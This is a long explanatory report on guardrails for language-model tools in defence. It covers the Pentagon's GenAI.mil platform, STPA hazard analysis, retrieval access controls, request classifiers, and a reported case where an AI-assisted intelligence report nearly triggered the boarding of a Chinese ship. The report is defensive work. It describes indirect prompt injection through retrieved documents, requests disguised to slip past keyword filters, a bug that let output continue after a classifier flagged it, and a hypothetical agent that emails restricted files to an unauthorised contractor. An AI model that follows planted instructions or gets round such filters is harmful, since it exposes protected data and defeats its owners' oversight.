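# Guardrails for language-model tools in defence: which hazards each one reduces and how to test them before fielding

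## Language-model tools in defence and what counts as a guardrail

Armed forces have begun to give their staff general-purpose software that drafts, summarises, translates and answers questions in ordinary language. The software is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a request by producing likely text, one piece at a time. Most users work at desks as planners, logisticians, contracting officers, analysts or recruiters. A language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and it can disclose information that its owner wanted to keep private. Organisations therefore add guardrails, which are technical or human measures that prevent a hazard or detect it before it causes harm. To choose suitable guardrails before fielding a tool (releasing it to its intended users for real work), an organisation needs some understanding of how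 the tool works and where it goes wrong.

### From likely text to actions

A language model computes which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats, without consulting a store of checked facts. Training makes true sentences more likely than false ones on many subjects. Where the training text was sparse or is out of date, however, the model still produces sentences that may be false but read like any others. Hallucination is the usual term for content that a model states as fact although neither its sources nor the world supports it.

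Most tools also choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and got a different list of suggestions on another day. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and they held conversations rather than scoring answers, so their work doesn't measure how often this happens in a current system. They also found that Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and concluded that such models were most directly suited to summarising and drafting in military work. Armed forces went on to deploy them largely for those purposes.

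In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents relevant to a question, and the language model answers from them. Typically, a program called an embedding model turns every passage in a collection into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a database stores the lists. The system converts each question in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the text that the language model receives. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER search tool, for example, holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and in June 2026 the office that runs it announced that it was moving this collection into the department's main AI platform (CDAO, 2026). The US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, works from a much smaller base of approved processes and system guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help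 Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

Retrieval gives the model current, local material and gives the reader a source to check the answer against. But the search may return the wrong passage or a superseded version of the right one, and the model may still write something the passage does not support. *Securing RAG* (2025) describes two further risks, both to security: leaks of sensitive data from the collection and manipulation of the system's behaviour.

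An agent is a language model with instructions and access to other software, so it can carry out a sequence of steps instead of returning one answer. In April 2026 a Pentagon official said that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026); by late June, CDAO was counting hundreds of thousands. Neither count separates agents that fill in forms from agents that change records in other systems, which is the distinction that matters for safety. A reader can catch a false statement in a tool's answer before it does any damage, but an agent that can send messages or update records itself may act on the false statement before anyone reads it.

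### What armed forces have deployed

The largest case on public record is GenAI.mil, which the US Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War) opened in December 2025. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) developed the platform. The office has since been renamed the Superintelligence Office, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, and users can now choose a model for the task. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), they can also upload files, have the system retrieve information from their own documents, and have it base answers on web searches.

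Officials have given user counts that measure different things. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. On 22 September a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it almost daily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later the head of CDAO put use at up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The number of people who use a tool in a week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so the two September figures agree only if Mazol's was out of date. It may have been, since the department had announced the same 1.7 million three weeks earlier. Mazol's figures are still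 the most informative, because they separate people who have tried the tool from people who depend on it.

At that size, even a small error rate produces many errors. CDO Magazine reports 57 million prompts by May 2026. If a filter with a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that a guardrail blocks or flags) of 1% had screened all of them, it would have stopped about 570,000 legitimate requests.

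The platform accepts controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified government information that needs specific safeguards. But Military Times reports that Navy guidance forbids users from entering personally identifiable or protected health information. The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The department is developing separate combat tools on classified networks. However, Mazol has said that the department will also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

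"Administration" is a broad category. According to Military Times, the department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, where a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. Those figures measure speed and labour. They don't show how many errors the writers caught or missed, which matters because an error in an operations order can have wider consequences than one in a travel claim.

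France took a similar route with more emphasis on national control. Since early 2025, its defence ministry has offered GenIAl.intradef to all its civilian and military staff (Ministère des Armées, 2025). The tool runs on the ministry's internal network and offers chat, drafting, translation and summaries. Army Recognition reports that in December 2025 the ministry also awarded a three-year framework agreement to the French developer Mistral AI, which the ministry's defence AI agency will oversee.

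### Hazards, failure modes and a chain that links them

A hazard is a state of the tool or its use that can lead to harm, such as a false answer that looks verified. A failure mode is a specific way the tool or its user goes wrong, such as inventing a fact or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. For example, a retrieval system that fetches a cancelled regulation has a failure mode. The resulting hazard is that a contracting officer has a fluent answer that cites a real regulation that is no longer in force. Harm occurs only if the officer acts on that answer.

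Safety engineers use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to examine a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and with what effect. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to avoid and identify which actions, by people or software, would be unsafe in context, whether or not any part has broken. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that people who build machine-learning products rarely use such methods before something goes wrong.

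The second method suits language models because they can create hazards without failing. A BSides Las Vegas (2025) talk on applying STPA to an AI decision-support system pointed out that such systems often function "correctly" and still produce unsafe outcomes. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical military case from Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each under proper controls. A user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The system works as designed, but its answer is an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single source contained and that is more sensitive than any of them.

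*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), a set of twelve slides hosted by the Systems Engineering Research Center, is the most useful guide to where guardrails belong. Charnetzki and Pomales did the work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in support of the Pentagon's developmental testing office. They applied STPA to a generic RAG system and drew a chain of four steps: a user enters a query, the system generates an output, a user takes an action or decision, and harm may occur.

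Charnetzki and Pomales place prevention guardrails between the user and the system. Access controls decide who can use the tool. Input vetting checks what reaches the model and blocks or alters anything that breaks a rule. User training is also a prevention guardrail, because much improper use is inadvertent. Detection guardrails come after the output. Provenance is a record of which sources an answer came from and how it was produced. Explainability is the extent to which a user can learn why the system gave that answer. Output vetting checks the answer against rules or sources before anyone uses it. The last defence is corrigibility, their term for the ability to override or correct an output or to switch to a fallback.

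They then reduced the many paths through this chain to six "critical hazard scenarios" and rated each for an example in which an analyst asks a RAG system about collected intelligence.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission severity | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | Trials of the detection guardrails with users; scores for answers and retrieval |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Deliberate attacks on the prevention guardrails and the system |
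| A user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Trials with users that include measures of trust |
| A user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | Trials of overrides and fallbacks with users |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Deliberate attacks on the prevention guardrails and the system |
| A harmless request draws unacceptable content | Low | Low | Deliberate attempts to provoke the specific content |

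Charnetzki and Pomales offer a method for planning tests, and its structure deserves more weight than their ratings, because the use case is fictional and they report no measurements. They don't report, for example, what share of bad answers users caught with provenance switched on, or how many attacks input vetting stopped. They write that comparing outputs with expert-written answers "can be effective" but present no data for it. The only scenario they rate high on both counts is a poor answer that nobody notices. That still seems right for an analyst's tool, and it shifts attention from the misuse of chatbots to the reader's ability to spot a mistake.

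The chain also has two gaps. Both of its input hazards come from users, through improper or malicious use. It leaves out outsiders who plant text in a document that the system later retrieves, and a team that vets only what users type will miss that route. The second gap is that the third step assumes a person decides whether to act on the output. An agent's output can itself be an action, in which case provenance that a person would have read before deciding can only be used in an investigation afterwards. A team applying the chain to an agent therefore has to decide where to put a human decision back in, or which automatic check will replace it.

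### Three different things called guardrails

Charnetzki and Pomales distinguish guardrails added to a system from robustness engineered into the model. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, makes the same distinction and uses "guardrails" only for components separate from the model that filter or adjust its inputs and outputs. That definition is narrower than the chain above, which also includes training and access rules. The reason for the distinction applies to both, since an organisation can test, tighten or replace a separate component without changing the model.

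A model can also be trained to refuse certain requests. Developers typically have people rate sample answers, then train the model towards the better-rated ones until it tends to decline those requests. The buyer cannot easily adjust this tendency because it is inside the model, and it can change whenever the developer issues a new version. On a platform with three vendors' models, one model may fulfil a request that another declines, whereas a filter around all three applies the same rule to each. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the company's own product as having safeguards at both "the model and platform level", so a tester who sees it block a request cannot tell from that alone which layer blocked it.

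GovTech overstates safety when it argues that if a guardrail detects a type of content with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. Accuracy also counts the harmless cases that a guardrail correctly lets through. If 5 requests in 100 are hazardous, a filter that lets everything through is 95% accurate but has a miss rate (the share of hazardous cases that a guardrail lets through) of 100%.

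In a third sense, guardrails are contract terms that limit what a customer may do with a tool. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, insisted on terms that would bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded use for any purpose it deemed lawful. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems, that Anthropic sued, and that a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal in August 2026. The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil. Contract terms do not inspect prompts or catch false answers, so a reviewer who finds "guardrails" in a vendor's papers should ask which of the three senses the vendor means.

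### Secure does not mean correct

All the models on GenAI.mil are accredited at Impact Level 5, a fact repeated in almost every announcement about the platform. Impact Levels are the department's grades for cloud services. Vincent explains that Level 5 is the highest authorisation for environments that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. Military Times reports a former official as saying that preparing a model for the platform involves security testing with the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government environment and is not used to train its public models.

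These assurances cover where information is held and who can access it, not whether an answer is true. Moving a model that invents regulation numbers from a public website to an accredited server does not make it more accurate. A tool can also answer accurately and still be unfit to hold sensitive files.

The two claims are easy to confuse because officials make them together. CDAO's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), says that certification makes the tools "secure for operational use" and, a few lines later, that retrieval and Google Search make outputs reliable and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. The accreditation is based on a defined standard, but CDAO gave no error rate, task or comparison to support the second claim. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some officials questioned the integrity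 of the platform's results early on, and some service members worried that drawing on stored web-search results by default could corrupt its output. Accreditation cannot resolve these concerns, though they do not establish how often the tool errs.

Evidence that answers are correct has to come from testing them. Charnetzki and Pomales propose several measures, including two that detect different faults. Faithfulness measures how closely an answer follows from the documents the system retrieved. Answer correctness measures how well the answer matches what an expert would have written. The officer's answer based on the cancelled regulation would score well on faithfulness but fail on correctness.

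## Listing a tool's hazards and matching each to a guardrail

Judging a guardrail requires first naming the hazard it should stop. A filter for offensive language, even one that works perfectly, will not stop a tool from giving a contracting officer a cancelled regulation. It is safer to identify hazards from the tool's intended use and then choose guardrails for them, because teams that start from a vendor's list of features tend to get guardrails for whatever hazards the vendor had in mind.

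### From a stated use to an assigned guardrail

The team begins by stating who will ask the tool questions, about what, with which documents, and what someone will do with the answer. "Administration" is too broad a description. "Contracting officers use the tool to find the rule that governs a purchase, and a supervisor signs the contract" is narrow enough, because it specifies a decision and the people involved. If officers later use the tool to judge whether a supplier is honest, the analysis does not cover that use.

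The team then draws the chain from request to action. Charnetzki and Pomales's generic chain (query, output, decision, harm) is a good starting point, but the text usually passes through more steps. For example, an officer pastes the answer into a memo, a supervisor signs the memo without seeing the tool, and a payments clerk acts on the signature. The team should trace the text until someone takes an action that is hard to undo, and mark every point where the text changes hands or form.

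At each link the team lists what can go wrong. For the contracting tool, the search may return a cancelled regulation, or the model may misstate a spending limit that the regulation gives correctly. The officer may see a real regulation number and accept the answer without checking further. The officer may then leave the citation out of the memo, so the supervisor has no way to check the answer.

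The team should next rate the harm each hazard could cause, before anyone mentions guardrails. Otherwise people mark a hazard as minor because they assume a filter or a careful colleague will catch it, and nobody then tests the filter against it. The rating should reflect how bad the worst credible result would be in the stated use and whether anyone could reverse it. Likelihood is harder to rate because a new tool has no record of failures.

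For each serious hazard, the team records which role could notice it in time, what evidence that person would have, and how many minutes or days they would have. "Users should check the output" specifies none of these. The supervisor in the example cannot notice a cancelled regulation unless the memo includes a date or a link. If no one could notice the hazard in time, the organisation should add a guardrail that prevents it, add an automatic check that detects it, or not use the tool for that task.

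The team assigns a guardrail only after this, and should write it as a requirement that somebody can test. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, give "the system should be safe" as an example of a requirement too vague to test. A testable requirement for the contracting tool would be that the software checks every regulation number in an answer against the register of regulations in force and flags any it cannot find. One guardrail can cover several hazards, but two guardrails that depend on the same tired officer paying attention give little more protection than one.

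### The four kinds of unsafe control action

Teams most easily miss things when listing what can go wrong, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes this step more systematic. STPA grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Tetteh and colleagues explain her insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed.

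After listing the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, an analyst using STPA draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Each controller, whether a person or a program, issues control actions such as an approval, a block or a release, and receives feedback about the results. The analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. A control action in such a context is called an unsafe control action, and for each one the analyst writes a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent it.

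Unsafe control actions come in four kinds, which a language-model tool can illustrate as follows:

- A controller fails to take an action that the situation requires. The search software returns a cancelled regulation and attaches no warning.
- A controller takes an action that is unsafe in the situation. An agent emails a summary of restricted files to a contractor who has no right to read them.
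- A controller takes a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order. An analyst releases a report at noon, and a colleague checks its sources at two o'clock.
- A controller stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long. A reviewer checks ten of a document's forty citations and approves it.

The agent in the second example may have written an excellent summary, and a test that scored only writing quality would give it full marks.

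Tetteh and colleagues applied the method to their own language-model tool, which drafts safety analyses. They treated the model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers and went through the four ways each control action could be unsafe. The hazards they found included an unlogged model call, a tampered description that steered the analysis, and a report emailed while the checking software still showed errors.

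Their software also guards against omissions. It creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the slot or write down why it doesn't apply. A team can do the same with a spreadsheet. In tests with models from five vendors, the software produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. With a list that long, a team needs its harm ratings to decide which entries to address first.

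A language model can add entries to a hazard list that people have drafted, but readers can't tell what is missing from a short list written by a weak model. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles that govern what the tool writes and all 8 that govern the machinery around it. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3, respectively. The scoring relied on matching words, so it shows that a topic came up, not that the analysis was sound. They also report that an apparent early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the run under fixed settings.

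The part of their design most worth copying in defence is a gate on distribution. The tool always writes a plain draft, so the engineer can read a faulty analysis and repair it, but it will not produce the PDF or send the email until the checks find no errors. An engineer can override the gate only by typing a justification, which the tool stores with the record of the run. However, the checks look for patterns such as vague wording, missing statements of confidence and unverified standards, so a false statement in precise, well-organised language could pass all of them.

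### Turning risks into statements of concern

The Pentagon's own method starts from written statements rather than diagrams. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced assessments and tools to help project leaders apply the department's policy memo on generative AI. The toolkit is a version of the department's broader Responsible AI Toolkit, which follows a sequence of six activities called SHIELD. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes the essence of SHIELD as "statements of concern", short factual statements that identify risks.

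The first three activities are Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, and Improve & Innovate. Roughly, a team works out what it should worry about, turns each worry into something it can measure, and changes the design in response. The remaining three cover evaluation, record-keeping, and continuous monitoring.

For the contracting tool, a team might write, "The tool can present a cancelled regulation as current, and the officer sees no date that would reveal the error." (This example does not come from the toolkit.) The team could make the concern measurable by collecting questions whose governing rule changed in the past year and counting how often the tool cites the old rule. It could then improve the design by adding the check against the register, and count again.

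The factual form is useful because people can dispute it. If a statement says the tool doesn't show dates, an engineer can reply that it does, and the team can check. An entry such as "hallucination risk: medium" gives the team nothing to check. But because each statement stands alone, readers may miss how hazards combine. For example, they may read one statement about false answers and another about reports that lose their citations without seeing that together these let a false answer spread widely. A team can fix this by attaching each statement to a link in its chain.

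*Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, by Yorkman and Reith of the Air Force Institute of Technology, offers a convenient starting list of hazards, divided into weaknesses in the model and threats by adversaries. It lists leaks of sensitive data, bias, misinformation and answers that conflict with the organisation's policies as weaknesses, and manipulated prompts and poisoned training data as threats. Using both headings helps to keep a list balanced, since security specialists tend to think of attackers and users tend to think of mistakes.

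### The report about a Chinese ship's cargo

A tool's false answer can influence a military operation. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East, while the United States was at war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

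The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

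Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN, which cited two sources as saying that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked further into the report, found that AI had helped to produce it and discovered the mistake. They called the operation off, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

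All public information about the incident comes from those four people. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so even the judgement that the report was "entirely false" rests on a source's word. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN also could not establish which AI tool the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or one designed for the government. The incident cannot count as evidence that any particular guardrail failed, because we don't know which guardrails the tool had.

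The failure mode is also uncertain. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination and writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", which may be right. But the known facts would also fit a system that matched the manifest to the wrong ship, misread an ambiguous term for a piece of industrial equipment, or repeated a false claim from an open source. Checking the answer against its sources could catch an invented conclusion, but not an accurate summary of a false web page.

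A team should rate the harm by what the episode could have led to, rather than by how it ended. The Maritime Executive describes the outcome as merely a misuse of resources, because officials caught the error. But CNN's text, as quoted by Slashdot, says any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The team should record that risk of armed conflict as the severity for a tool whose answers can reach people who order boardings.

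### Where a guardrail could have broken the chain

We can only infer which guardrail would have helped, because the tool and its settings are unknown. Examining each link in the chain still shows which guardrails had a realistic chance of helping and which had little.

A filter for hazardous requests would probably have let the analyst's question through, because helping an intelligence analyst with a suspicious manifest looks like exactly what a defence tool should do. Access controls reduce a different hazard, the exposure of secret data. If the analyst used a public chatbot, entering secret signals intelligence would have been a serious data spill, whatever the answer. The access controls may have worked as intended if the chatbot ran on an approved classified network, but the answer would have been just as false. A tighter statement of use might have helped more, by allowing the tool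 to find and translate shipping records but reserving the identification of weapons-related cargo for a specialist.

If the error began when the system gathered its material, a check on the sources could have helped. It might have confirmed that every document referred to the same ship, or marked uncorroborated open-source claims. A source check would have found nothing wrong if the documents were sound and the model invented the link to a weapons programme.

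Output vetting, which checks the answer after the model has written it, had a better chance of catching the claim about nuclear components. Software or a second model could have compared the claim with the manifest and the intercepts and flagged it if neither supported it. But intelligence analysts often draw conclusions that no single document states, so a check that rejected every such inference would make the tool useless to them. A more workable rule would let the inference through with a label listing the evidence it rests on.

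The analyst had access to the intelligence about the manifest and time to read it before any aircraft launched, but The Maritime Executive reports that the analyst did not detect the error. Provenance could have helped by showing the relevant line of the manifest beside the claim. So could requiring a second analyst to identify the cargo from the original documents before seeing the chatbot's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a plausible explanation, but CNN's sources don't describe what the analyst was thinking.

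After that, each recipient had less to go on and less time. Commanders received a finished report and treated it as regular intelligence. A rule requiring independent confirmation before any boarding could have stopped the chain of events here, even if nobody suspected AI. The officials caught the problem when they looked more closely just before the operation. Neither Schuler nor Slashdot reports what prompted them to look. The system had a working guardrail, though a late one, only if this was a routine review and not the result of someone happening to have doubts.

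One of CNN's sources, quoted by Hindustan Times, said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Speed matters because analysis has to include time to notice errors. If a tool cuts the time needed to write a report from days to minutes but review takes as long as before, people under pressure will be tempted to shorten the review too.

The Pentagon already had principles that called for traceable, reliable and governable AI, with people exercising appropriate judgement over its use. But according to Schuler, CNN reported that there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information and that different organisations followed different safety procedures. If each hazard is assigned to a named role, a watch officer knows which claim to trace and when, which a principle of traceability doesn't specify. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of earlier comparable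 errors, although it gives no number, so the need may extend beyond one analyst.

### What the second use of AI changed

Turning an analyst's notes into a standard report looks like the safest task for a language model, because the analyst supplies the content and the model supplies headings and house style. An organisation that rated hazards task by task might well have rated formatting the least hazardous.

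In this case the first answer introduced the error, and the formatting probably mattered as much because it helped the error spread. A reader may discount a reply that is visibly from a chatbot. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers have good reason to take that format seriously, because for years it meant that a trained person had worked through the evidence. A language model can produce the same document without that work. Rewriting may also remove useful cues, such as a "possibly" or an admission that the identification rested on one source, but it is unknown whether that happened here.

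Testing the formatting step alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because the second output could have scored perfectly on faithfulness by reproducing the first one exactly, including the false cargo. A team therefore has to test the two uses in sequence, by inserting a false finding at the start and seeing whether anyone or anything stops it before the report goes out.

A distribution gate like the one Tetteh and colleagues built could guard this link. The analyst could read and edit a draft freely, but the system would not release it in the official format until each claim that could justify an operation had a source and the name of a person who had checked it. In an emergency the analyst could override the gate and give a reason, which recipients would see. The gate would have to be in the system that distributes intelligence reports, because an analyst could get round a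 gate in the chatbot by pasting the text into a template.

A general label such as "prepared with AI assistance" is easier to apply but weaker. It might have prompted the officials to look sooner. But as more staff use these tools, most reports will carry the label, and readers will have no reason to treat one differently from another. A commander would know what to question if reports marked the claims that came from a model and recorded who verified them.

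### Failure modes and the mechanisms that should stop them

The same matching works for the failure modes that most defence tools share. A data spill occurs when information reaches a system or person not authorised to hold it. Injected instructions, or prompt injection, are text that makes a model obey an attacker; the injection is indirect when the model reads the text in a document or web page. Overtrust is the usual result of automation bias.

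Each of these hazards has a guardrail with a plausible mechanism, which gives reason to expect that the guardrail will work but doesn't show that it does. Yorkman and Reith's survey describes the limitations of several guardrails. Keyword filters have limited effect against prompts written to avoid the keywords. Asking a model to state its confidence often leads to high error rates. Systems that monitor responses often lack the speed and accuracy to detect threats in real time during critical missions. When the survey was written, no provably secure design could completely prevent a model from memorising and leaking private information in its training data, which is one reason Yorkman and Reith recommend monitoring outputs as well as restricting inputs.

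The table sets out how each group of guardrails should help.

| Failure mode | Access controls and input vetting | Provenance, explanations and output vetting | User training and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Access rules limit who can ask; a filter blocks requests for forbidden purposes | Output vetting withholds forbidden content that a disguised request has drawn out | Training tells users which purposes the owner forbids, which prevents honest mistakes |
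| Data spill | Access rules confine each search to files the user may read; a filter stops sensitive text before it reaches the model | Output vetting stops sensitive text before it leaves; provenance shows which files it came from | Training teaches users what not to enter; a reviewer judges whether a combined answer is more sensitive than its parts |
| Injected instructions | Vetting of retrieved documents removes or isolates text that looks like a command; limits on the tool's permissions restrict what a hijacked model can do | Output vetting stops actions that the user's request does not explain; provenance helps investigators find the planted text | A person approves serious actions before an agent carries them out |
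| False answer | Little direct effect, because an ordinary question can draw a false answer | Provenance puts the source beside the claim; output vetting flags claims that the source does not support | A reviewer with subject knowledge checks the claims on which a decision depends |
| Missing or outdated source | Vetting of the document collection removes or labels cancelled versions | Provenance shows dates and versions; output vetting makes the tool decline when the search finds nothing relevant | A reviewer who knows the field notices that a document is absent or superseded |
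| Overtrust | Little direct effect, although access rules can keep untrained users away from high-stakes tasks | Citations make checking quicker; explanations and warnings show where support is weak | Training shows users typical errors; a second reviewer starts from the sources instead of the answer |

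## Access controls and checks on what users type

Some hazards come from what users type, usually without bad intent. Users may give the tool work that its owner never analysed, as when a contracting officer asks a regulation finder whether a supplier is honest. They may also paste in data that doesn't belong there. For example, a Navy clerk who enters a sailor's medical note in GenAI.mil breaks a rule even though the system is accredited.

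Users may also misuse a tool deliberately. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, the Pentagon's former deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, imagines a disgruntled service member asking an AI tool for a plan to evade security rules and sell classified data. She notes that Edward Snowden needed years to learn the National Security Agency's systems, whereas a tool trained on network designs could help a novice find the gaps. An outsider with a stolen account poses much the same threat, and an access system cannot easily tell such an intruder from an employee. Eoyang points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign whose operators used the credentials of legitimate users.

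### Who is asking, and what the tool may fetch for them

Access control starts when the user signs in and the system looks up that person's role, clearance and projects. These determine which tools the person can open and, for an agent, which actions it may take on their behalf. In a RAG tool they should also determine which documents the search can return, so the system should check permissions before any documents reach the model.

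Many systems fetch the passages closest to a query first and then discard any that the user may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a study in which this design exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. The alternative is to write the permissions into the database query, so that the search excludes forbidden rows. In another study the survey cites, that change cut leakage between separate groups of users from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second system leaked very little to begin with. Both studies also counted what the search exposed, which may never have appeared in an answer. The reasoning for checking permissions early is still sound, because a passage that the system never fetches can't leak at a later step.

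The zero result also depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues report that one group of defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. A military file store with years of copied and renamed folders could easily have that many wrong labels, so a team should check a sample by hand before it relies on the filter.

Telling a model who the user is and what they may see is not a reliable substitute for access controls in the database. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested versions of this approach on models that turn questions into database queries. Models that leaked less tended to refuse questions the user was entitled to ask, while those that answered freely risked revealing data outside the user's role. A separate verification step made refusals more precise but didn't remove the trade-off. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result for retrieval, where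 an AI filter based on users' roles did slightly worse over 389 queries than a simple fixed filter.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) nevertheless argues for more judgement in access control. Fixed permissions do little to limit what a model does with text it has already received, so the paper proposes that systems weigh the purpose of each question and the sensitivity of what the search returns. The concern is fair, since Garrett Lee's hypothetical assistant, which combined permitted records into an assessment of which units would struggle, would have passed every fixed check. But the proposal relies on the kind of learned judgement that has done worse in tests. One compromise is to let a learned check withhold material that the fixed permissions allow, but never release material that they forbid.

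Permissions also have to cover everyone who will see the output. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an email assistant that helps a user reply to various senders. A helpful draft could quote from a file that the user is allowed to read but the recipient is not. The paper recommends using ordinary software to enforce these permissions the same way every time, instead of relying on the model to apply them.

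None of these measures restrains an authorised user. Only 16 of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey model such a user, so there is little research on the insider a defence organisation has most reason to worry about.

### Rules that look for sensitive data

A pattern rule searches the user's text and uploaded files for text in a known format. A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four. Classified documents carry markings such as "SECRET" at the top and bottom of each page. Rules for these take very little computing power, and a user can see at once why a rule flagged something.

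Keyword and pattern filters fail in predictable ways. A nine-digit part number may trigger the rule for Social Security numbers, while a secret that someone types from memory has no marking for the filter to detect. GovTech recommends going beyond keyword lists to machine-learning filters that take account of meaning, and suggests running personal-data filters on both inputs and outputs. It gives no miss rates for these filters. A team can measure its own by planting invented personnel records and marked dummy documents among ordinary requests and counting how many get through.

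When a check matches a personal identifier, software can often replace the number with a placeholder and let the request proceed, so the user still gets an answer. When it matches a classification marking on an unclassified network, the software should block the request and report it. In that case the spill began before anyone opened the chatbot, because the document was already on the wrong computer.

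### A classifier that scores the request

Organisations use a request classifier to detect harmful purposes expressed in ordinary words, which patterns can't catch. The classifier is a separate model that scores each request for risk. The owner sets a threshold, and a lower one catches more hazardous requests but also causes more false alarms. GovTech suggests grading the response by score, for example logging a request that scores below about a third of the scale, warning the user in the middle third and blocking the request above that.

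*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such filters. The team starts with a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each topic. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and disguises some of them as attackers would. The team uses these examples and harmless text to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scores each answer as it is generated and can stop it midway.

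With these classifiers in place, the system refused over 95% of disguised harmful requests held back from training, against 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. When people attacked an earlier prototype, Sharma and colleagues also found a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more pieces of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test therefore has to include the software that acts on the classifier's score.

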